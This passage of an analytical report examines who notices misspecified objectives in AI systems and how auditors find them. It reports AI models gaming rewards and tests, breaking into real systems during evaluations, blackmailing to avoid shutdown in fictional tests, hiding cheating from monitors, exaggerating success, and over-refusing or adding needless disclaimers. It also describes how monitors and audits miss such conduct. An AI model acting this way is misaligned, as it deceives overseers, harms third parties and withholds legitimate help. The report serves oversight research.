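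A case from Guerdan and colleagues is closer to a misspecified objective. A data science director at a large education company had a tool that scored essays from one to six. The team first tuned it on the most prominent measure in the field, which penalizes each error by the square of its size. Suppose an essay has a 50% chance of deserving a six, a 30% chance of a five and a 20% chance of a four. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.1 for guessing six and 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 for guessing five, so five is the safer guess even though six is the most likely score. The tool almost never awarded a six, and some students submitted as many as 60 attempts to get one. Users made the problem hard to ignore, but the team itself diagnosed it and fixed it by switching to a measure that left some chance of a perfect score.

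### Asking users to look for faults

Deng and colleagues report that since 2023, company teams have been asking users to help test products and find unusual cases that their own staff would miss. These users usually become involved after the team has settled the main features. They are then well placed to find bad outputs, but it is late to question the objective. Managers are also often reluctant to let outsiders see experimental features.

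In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2022) interviewed practitioners who already involved users in algorithm auditing. The practitioners had trouble finding and motivating suitable users, guiding the users' searches, and turning their reports into something the team could act on.

Teams evaluating products based on large language models also prefer evidence that leads to an obvious fix. According to *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), practitioners wanted automated tests but relied heavily on their own intuition, users' feedback and experts' opinions. When they didn't fully trust their metrics, they kept the few they could act on. This is a practical way to improve a product, but a team may drop a measure that casts doubt on the whole objective because nobody knows how to act on it.

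Specialist testers can have similar blind spots. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce something harmful. They found that subtler risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release, and blamed this partly on organizational resistance and a lack of research with users. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, which may explain some of what they missed.

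### Staff with responsibility but little authority

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019, found that the threat of disastrous press coverage was the most common spur to action. Some staff got their managers' attention by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" The prospect of outside scrutiny can therefore help a company find faults even when no outsider examines its system.

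Eleven of the 26 volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs. In several companies, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to be released, and it took their results to persuade managers to create a full-time team. These employees had the access and ability to find problems before release, but their companies had not assigned anyone to look for them.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly, but ethics staff couldn't require them to change anything, despite having an official role. Teams often consulted them only after training a model, when a major change would delay the launch. Several interviewees had good experiences of being consulted early, when they could still shape a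 product's direction.

The burden of proof was also uneven. To limit a harmful feature, an intern at a company that depended on engagement had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving it alone. He never saw evidence that strong, partly because the company's data systems were not designed to produce it. Frequent reorganizations, which gave him three bosses in three months, made such work harder. Staff who pursued these problems also risked their career prospects, since companies tended to judge people by the main metrics.

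In one interview, a director at a large technology company said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". But academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Interviews seldom reveal such blind spots, because people can't describe what they haven't noticed, but here the researchers could compare the director's account with outside evidence.

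Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the most secretive companies are probably underrepresented. The researchers also told participants that they were interested in organizational barriers, which invited complaints. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues mention that companies give this work low priority. The complaint is hard to dismiss when so many studies agree, but many of the studies were looking for obstacles, so they provide less evidence about how often staff succeed.

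### What outside auditors say

Outside auditors also struggle to get companies to act. *Who Audits the Auditors?* cataloged 438 individuals and 189 organizations involved in algorithm auditing or closely related work, and surveyed auditors about the barriers they face. As Ali and colleagues note, 80% of those surveyed had made recommendations that were not implemented, and the survey found a widespread lack of "buy-in" from the audited organizations. An auditor who saw a client reject one recommendation out of fifty would count toward the 80%, so the figure doesn't show what share of recommendations were rejected. Some of the rejected advice may have been wrong or too expensive.

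Auditors usually need a company's permission to examine its private models. The ten experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) said that companies grant this access voluntarily, and that pressure to release products quickly can conflict with the time an evaluation needs. An auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, and a company can refuse access to one it expects to be difficult. Clients also tend to judge auditors informally, by reputation and impressions of their past work.

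### The case for auditing from inside

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a procedure for internal audits that a small team developed at Google. Rakova and colleagues point out that internal auditors have more data than outsiders and can finish their work before release. They can also ask why a team chose its label while the label is still easy to change. Most outside audits begin after release, when the system may already have harmed people.

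A healthcare analyst interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues found the sort of fault that is easier to see from inside. The analyst's team was building a model to identify patients at risk of celiac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. Then the analyst realized that only patients who had already looked ill to their doctors had test results, whereas the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The team could not find a way around this and abandoned the project. An outsider who saw only the accuracy figures would have had little reason to object, and the public would not have heard about the case if researchers hadn't asked.

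But this analyst was part of the team and could question its assumptions early. An internal auditor who arrives just before launch lacks much of that advantage, and may have no more power than an outsider to stop the release. Speaking up can also feel risky. Several people interviewed by Ali and colleagues cited Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the internal audit proposal whose departure from Google made headlines, as evidence.

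Internal auditors also need a record of how the team chose its objective. Many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed recommend that companies document early choices, such as how they defined the problem, as well as later test results. Without such a record, an auditor who joined CarCorp at the end would have found a model that predicted whether credit scores were above 500, and would have had to rely on someone remembering that the team originally wanted to know what dealers would do.

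## Who noticed first when language models were rewarded for the wrong thing

CarCorp's last objective was to predict whether a person's credit score is above 500. A company that trains a chatbot can't state its objective so briefly, because the score used in training comes from several sources. The model may also learn to pursue something that none of those sources was meant to measure.

### How a language model gets its objective

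Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, for ChatGPT, the score for each response combines a set of reward signals.

Some reward signals come directly from people, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Others come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict such judgments, which can score far more responses than people could read. Still others come from automatic graders, which can, for example, run a program the model has written and check whether it passes tests. All of these signals are proxies. Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that user ratings stand in for helpful conversation and passing tests stands in for working code.

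The weight of each signal matters too. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 in user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 70% of the reward and user ratings for 30%, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If the split is 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so training favors flattery even though neither signal has changed.

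A complete list of signals and weights would show what training rewards, but not what the model has learned to pursue. A model rewarded for passing tests might learn to write working code or to satisfy whatever is checking its work, and the two behave alike as long as the tests are sound. To tell them apart, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, trained a model called o3 on assumptions about what people wanted and what the grader preferred, then tested it where the two conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favored what the grader preferred, and this preference grew as training went on.

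### GPT-4o and flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. People usually call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the people who rate a model's answers.

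OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model then did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data the company had just added to training. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that counts approval, much as the hospital algorithm did well when its predictions were compared with spending. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

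Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers over the testers' impressions.

Users soon made more specific complaints. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT provided them. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

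Users were the first to say publicly what was wrong, though the testers had noticed something earlier. OpenAI was also watching its internal signals that weekend, so it might have caught the problem without the complaints, though perhaps not as quickly.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer account that followed on May 2. In that account, OpenAI said it had overruled its testers, which is fairly credible because the admission was embarrassing. The explanation of the cause is less conclusive, because OpenAI called it an early assessment and nobody outside the company could retrain the model without the extra signal to see whether the flattery went away.

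OpenAI had the model, the reward signals and the testers' comments, so lack of access can't explain this failure. The explanation based on methods fits much better. Incentives may also have played a part, because a vague doubt is a weak reason to hold back a product that users seem to like.

### METR's counts of reward hacking

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them long programming and research tasks to see what they can do alone. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that several new models had been cheating on these tasks. For example, when asked to write a fast program, o3 found the correct answer already stored in the scoring software and returned it instead of calculating it.

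The frequency of cheating varied greatly between sets of tasks. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that cheating was perhaps more common on RE-Bench because models could read the whole scoring program, though the tasks were also harder. An overall rate would therefore be a poor guide to how such a model behaves on a particular task.

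METR also tried telling the model not to cheat. It ran o3 twenty times with each version of the instructions for one task.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

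Each row covers only twenty runs, so these differences could easily be chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behavior. Still, o3 seemed to understand what people wanted. When METR showed it one of its own plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. The Alzheimer's scenario was somewhat contrived, and METR couldn't rule out that the model would behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

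METR's staff looked for cheating by reading runs with suspiciously high scores, and on HCAST they also used another model to flag runs for them to review. In a trial on an older model, both methods found the same two cases, flagging found two more, and reading high-scoring runs found one that flagging had missed. Each method missed at least one of the five cases, so METR's totals are probably too low.

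METR made these counts as an outsider, but OpenAI researchers had published examples three months earlier, in March 2025, of models planning in their reasoning to cheat during training, as Rogero notes. METR added independent numbers and showed that models also cheated on tasks the developer had not set. A model earns no reward on METR's tests, so cheating there is evidence that it learned to cheat in training, but only the developer could check which training tasks had caused this.

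### Goblins

One of the clearest records of users and staff both helping to notice a problem comes from a sillier case. In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new model GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and the company began looking into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. The increase didn't seem alarming, and the company did not find the cause until a later model, GPT-5.4, made the habit much more obvious to users and staff.

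*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as in other ChatGPT responses. Staff then compared training outputs that mentioned these creatures with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality favored the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the data sets. The habit also spread to responses without that personality, partly because later training reused some of the model's own writing.

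OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company told the new model not to mention goblins in coding work unless they were relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* recounts that this instruction became public when OpenAI posted some of its code online. The full explanation appeared a few days later.

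Users could count mentions of goblins as well as the developers could, but they could not have found the cause because they had no access to the reward scores. In the hospital study, outsiders knew what the algorithm predicted and had the medical records to show what was wrong with it, but outsiders who study a chatbot's behavior seldom have equivalent information.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They were apparently trying to get credit for exercises they had not solved in the intended way. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13 and that Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a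 customer to find out whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On July 20, a day after an internal alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew it was involved, but some of OpenAI's staff had seen related behavior weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents going online when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

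Rogero, citing a talk by OpenAI staff in early August, writes that the company was unaware of the agents' misbehavior until it caused a system crash in early July. But according to the company's later technical report, employees on some teams had already seen parts of the problem, while the monitoring system failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

An outside evaluator had also given a partial warning. On June 26, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. The other model, an internal research model, carried out most of the breach. METR's warning was about cheating on tests, and it would have been hard to foresee an attack on another company from that.

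OpenAI's review connected the behavior to training. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent was rewarded for copying an answer it should have worked out. This evidence supports the view that a misspecified objective contributed to the breach, but it doesn't prove that the breach would not have happened without it. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still slip through. METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research later examined one week of the episode at OpenAI's request.

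The disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security evaluations that were supposed to be offline. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident of its own, dating from January. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed this incident. A second search covered about 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

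The planned outside review helped uncover a fault before METR began investigating. Anthropic also withdrew part of its first account, in which it had relied on Claude's stated belief that the targets were simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward that conclusion. Its audits before release had not led it to expect misconduct this severe. The link to a misspecified objective is weaker here because Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in training.

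OpenAI and Anthropic have both pointed to their training environments as a source of the problem, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and that Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

### Faults that developers found in training

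AI developers have been publishing their own misspecified objectives for at least a decade. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent in a boat-racing game that was rewarded for points, so it went in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. OpenAI had little reason to hide this, since the agent was a research experiment that nobody depended on.

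Anthropic has also disclosed faults closer to its commercial products. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reports that it noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack only late in training, and then began building tools to catch such problems sooner. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, which served as a proxy for honesty. Staff caught this before release.

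By spring, the company was creating new training environments faster than it could check them. (An environment is one or more practice tasks and the means of scoring the results.) In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and let those back in only once they were fixed. Some of the faults had survived because human reviewers had dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms.

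Anthropic's account is the best evidence so far for selective publicity, because the company found and corrected many faults that no outsider could have seen. It published the account at the end of August, when its models' break-ins had already made its training a public issue, and it had an interest in showing that it had been careful. Anthropic argued that its checks may have prevented worse incidents. An accompanying experiment partly supports this, since a model that the company deliberately trained on faulty environments attacked other companies' systems in simulations. But nobody outside Anthropic has counted the faults its reviewers missed.

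Anthropic also found that it had accidentally let the reward depend on some models' chains of thought, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem. Developers try to avoid this because a model may learn to write notes that score well but leave out its real reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that one error exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought to the reward and also affected two earlier models. At that rate, a random sample of 100 chains would include at least one exposed chain more than 99.9% of the time, so anyone at the company who thought to look could easily have detected the error. Redwood could criticize the process only because Anthropic had disclosed the error.

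Developers now also look for bad behavior directly, without waiting for a reward signal to seem suspicious. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first family of models that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. The assessment found several problems, including that the models were willing to take seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Companies publish many such results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, includes a note on reward hacking. The 2026 break-ins showed that these audits can still miss behavior that appears only in situations nobody thought to test.

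### A benchmark that rejected correct answers

Sometimes the fault is in a test widely used to compare models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI released it in 2024 to replace a flawed earlier set, after three experts had checked each of 1,699 candidate problems. Companies compare and advertise models by their benchmark scores, so a benchmark's errors can influence what they build even when no one uses it as a reward signal in training.

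In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that the problem never mentioned. Because the audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, the same rate probably doesn't apply to the other 362 problems in the benchmark, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the total.

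OpenAI had some incentive to find this fault. Progress on the benchmark had slowed, and tests that reject correct answers make good models look worse than they are. But the company also reported a problem that made models look better. All the leading models it tested, including its own, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which meant the models had seen that material in training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible. The outside evaluator Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

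After finding that the benchmark was too strict, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. Four months later, Cursor, which sells a coding tool built on other companies' models, found that SWE-bench Pro was too easy to cheat. According to Rogero, Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and judged that in 63% of the successful ones, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

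### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful requests. It saw some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company except o3. OpenAI found that Claude models followed their developers' instructions well when users tried to override them. The Claude models also refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, which reduced errors but made the models less useful.

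A competitor is an unusual outsider because it has a developer's expertise and test suites but no stake in defending the product. The exercise therefore removed some of the incentives and shared assumptions that might stop a company from seeing its own faults, but not all of them, since Anthropic and OpenAI build similar products in similar ways and had agreed to cooperate. Neither company could inspect the other's reward signals. Anthropic could observe that GPT-4o was too agreeable, but it needed OpenAI's account to connect this with user ratings.

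### Less cheating, or less visible cheating

Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulation of the most serious Claude incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models were far less likely to cheat during complex tasks.

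Detected cheating may fall because the developer has repaired the faulty rewards, or because the model has learned to cheat in ways that the monitor doesn't catch. When OpenAI's researchers penalized models in 2025 for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, some models kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. METR therefore recommended fixing the flaw in the scoring program instead of punishing the model for exploiting it, and warned that if blatant cheating disappeared, evaluators would need to look more carefully.

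Outsiders can still find cheating in ordinary use. In August 2026, the research group Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for cases where models exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. According to Rogero, nearly 2% of the sessions included a flagrant or highly consequential case. Transluce could not tell from the records which rewards had taught the models to do this.

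The table below separates the four steps for the main cases. Outsiders noticed several of the problems early, but only the developers traced any of them to a particular reward.

| Case | Noticed | Confirmed | Acted | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery (2025) | OpenAI's testers, vaguely; then users | OpenAI | OpenAI, within days | Users, then OpenAI |
| o3's cheating on METR's tasks (2025) | METR | METR, for the behavior but not its cause in training | METR left detected cheating out of its reported scores | METR |
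| Goblins (2025–26) | Users and OpenAI staff | OpenAI | OpenAI | Users, then OpenAI |
| Mythos Preview's reward hacking (2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, before release | Anthropic |
| Reward exposed to chains of thought (2026) | Anthropic, after it had affected several models | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| SWE-bench Verified (2026) | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI stopped reporting scores | OpenAI |
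| Hugging Face breach (2026) | OpenAI staff saw early signs; Hugging Face found the break-in | OpenAI | OpenAI, after the breach | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Claude's break-ins during evaluations (2026) | Anthropic, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic, for the behavior but not a single cause | Anthropic | Anthropic |

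## Experiments on what auditors need in order to find and report a fault

OpenAI and METR differ in what they can see of a model, what they stand to lose and how they test, so comparing their findings can't show which difference mattered. In an experiment, researchers can change one or more of these factors and keep the rest the same. The best experiment on incentives involves factories in India rather than AI. In the experiments on tools and access, researchers plant a fault in an AI model so that they know what an auditor should find.

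### Who pays the pollution auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have an auditor visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. These auditors are called third parties, but the plants choose and pay them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happened when plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

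The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers moved a randomly chosen half to a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000. Near the end of that year, engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

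Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. For all pollutants together, 56% of the engineers' readings were within the limits, compared with 85% of the auditors', so auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system reduced that share to about 5%.

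Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant didn't choose and pay them. Differences in skill between firms can't explain this gap, and neither can access, since auditors visited the plants and took samples under both systems.

Incentives probably affected whether auditors took readings at all, as well as what they reported. Under the old system, plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors apparently filed readings they had never taken.

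Plants responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. About six months after the last visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping their readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

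Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked at the same time, so they can't say how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they did not randomize its timing. They doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, because an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting more accurately.

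The experiment is strong evidence that incentives can make people conceal a known kind of fault. It is weaker evidence about misspecified objectives, because every auditor in Gujarat knew which pollutants to measure and what the limits were. A bonus for accuracy might not have helped auditors find the hospital algorithm's fault if they had measured accuracy against spending. The Gujarat auditors were also contractors, so the experiment did not test people auditing their own employer, though a developer's employees depend on the company at least as much as contractors do.

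### Lessons from other kinds of audit

*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, uses the Gujarat trial to argue that companies should not choose or pay the people who audit their AI systems, and the same issue arises for evaluators of frontier models. The paper describes the trial as a test of who pays, but the reform had four parts, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. Other research the paper cites also supports its argument. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Emissions-testing stations with more chances to sell customers other services are more likely to pass cars that should fail. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

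The evidence is mixed on whether requiring auditors to rotate between clients solves that last problem, since auditors who move on take their knowledge of the client with them. This loss could be serious in AI, where it may take a long time just to understand how a large platform's data fit together.

Raji and colleagues would prefer a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay. They also favor a register of audit results and a board to oversee auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. Independent auditors also need training. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomized trial found that training and peer review made them more consistent.

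The paper calls poor access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. Every audit system it surveyed in other industries gave auditors some way to see confidential information. But access on the company's terms may not help much. The accounting firm PwC missed major violations in its factory inspections, partly because managers screened its information and interviews.

Raji and colleagues suggest that access may matter only when auditors are also independent. Under the old system in Gujarat, for example, auditors could take samples at the outlet pipe but still filed false readings. The Gujarat case can't show whether independence is enough without access, because all the auditors could enter the plants.

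### AuditBench

An honest auditor still has to find the fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested which tools help, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model anyone can download. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some resemble faults that developers have found in their own products, such as flattering users, agreeing with them when they are wrong, and writing code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem. Others are more unusual, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

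The researchers implanted each behavior by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers or a stronger method that also penalized confessions. With 14 behaviors, two ways of implanting them and two ways of concealing them, this produced 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before the training against confessing, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

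The investigator was also an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another AI judged whether any of them was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, including ordinary chat alone. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs a view of the model's internals? | Investigations that identified the behavior |
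|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Forced openings, with prompts from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's side, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual conversation format, so it may reveal things it learned to hide as an assistant. In a forced opening, the model continues a reply that the investigator has begun. In the third method, the model writes what a user might say next. This third method worked well on models that praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed them but treated everyone else normally. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then posed as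 an Anthropic employee. The investigator identified the behavior in 29 of 32 attempts on the versions with weaker concealment training.

When the investigator had to write its own prompts for these methods, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with ordinary chat. It did better when a second model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once.

Tools that examined or altered the models' internals helped only with the easiest group, the document-trained models with weaker concealment. On those models, the five tools averaged a 47% success rate, compared with 40% for ordinary chat. On models with stronger concealment, these tools reduced success by three or four points.

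The 58% figure depends heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviors. Text completion with a helper succeeded 87% and 83% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since all four groups were the same size, it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. One likely reason is that a model trained on documents about its own fault will produce similar documents when asked to continue a text. A developer's model usually picks up a fault through rewards, not from documents describing it, so the lower figure may be a better guide to how well the method would work there. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points.

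These successful tools are called "black-box", but not everyone who can use the model can use them. Someone using an ordinary chat window can't remove the conversation format or write the start of the model's reply. A company can let an auditor do both without revealing the weights, so this access is relatively easy to grant.

### Evidence the investigator had but did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by asking an AI whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behavior. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the investigator, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

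One reason was that the investigator neglected good tools. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it without a helper.

Other tools distracted the investigator. When it read Petri's reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with ordinary chat, and in half of those investigations it used the questions to follow up ideas from Petri. Pushing a model toward honesty made the model confess to faults it didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

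The third reason was that the investigator failed to interpret the evidence. The internals of the models that faked test results showed activity related to the format of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Petri's reports described another model growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. This was the implanted behavior, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

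People make similar mistakes. OpenAI's testers felt something was off about GPT-4o before its release, but they did not identify the problem as flattery. These mistakes count against a simple version of the access explanation, in which anyone who can see the evidence will find the fault.

In July 2025, Anthropic reported mixed results from its auditing agents. One agent held hundreds of conversations with a model at once and found seven of ten implanted behaviors, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agent had trouble with subtle behaviors, such as self-promotion, and with behaviors that were hard to trigger.

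A second agent discovered a model's hidden goal in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this task to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar task.

Evidence that an auditor records can also fail to reach the person who reads its report. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave Anthropic's automated auditor five models, three of which they had trained to misbehave fairly openly. The auditor's notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the bad behavior when it occurred, but its overall report and average scores flagged only one of the three models. A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all three within two hours and cleared the other two.

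This was a single test with one experienced person, and none of the models had learned to hide. The averages obscured the serious cases partly because all five models generally behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. Even so, a company that reads only the summary could miss a fault that its own audit recorded.

### How much access an auditor needs

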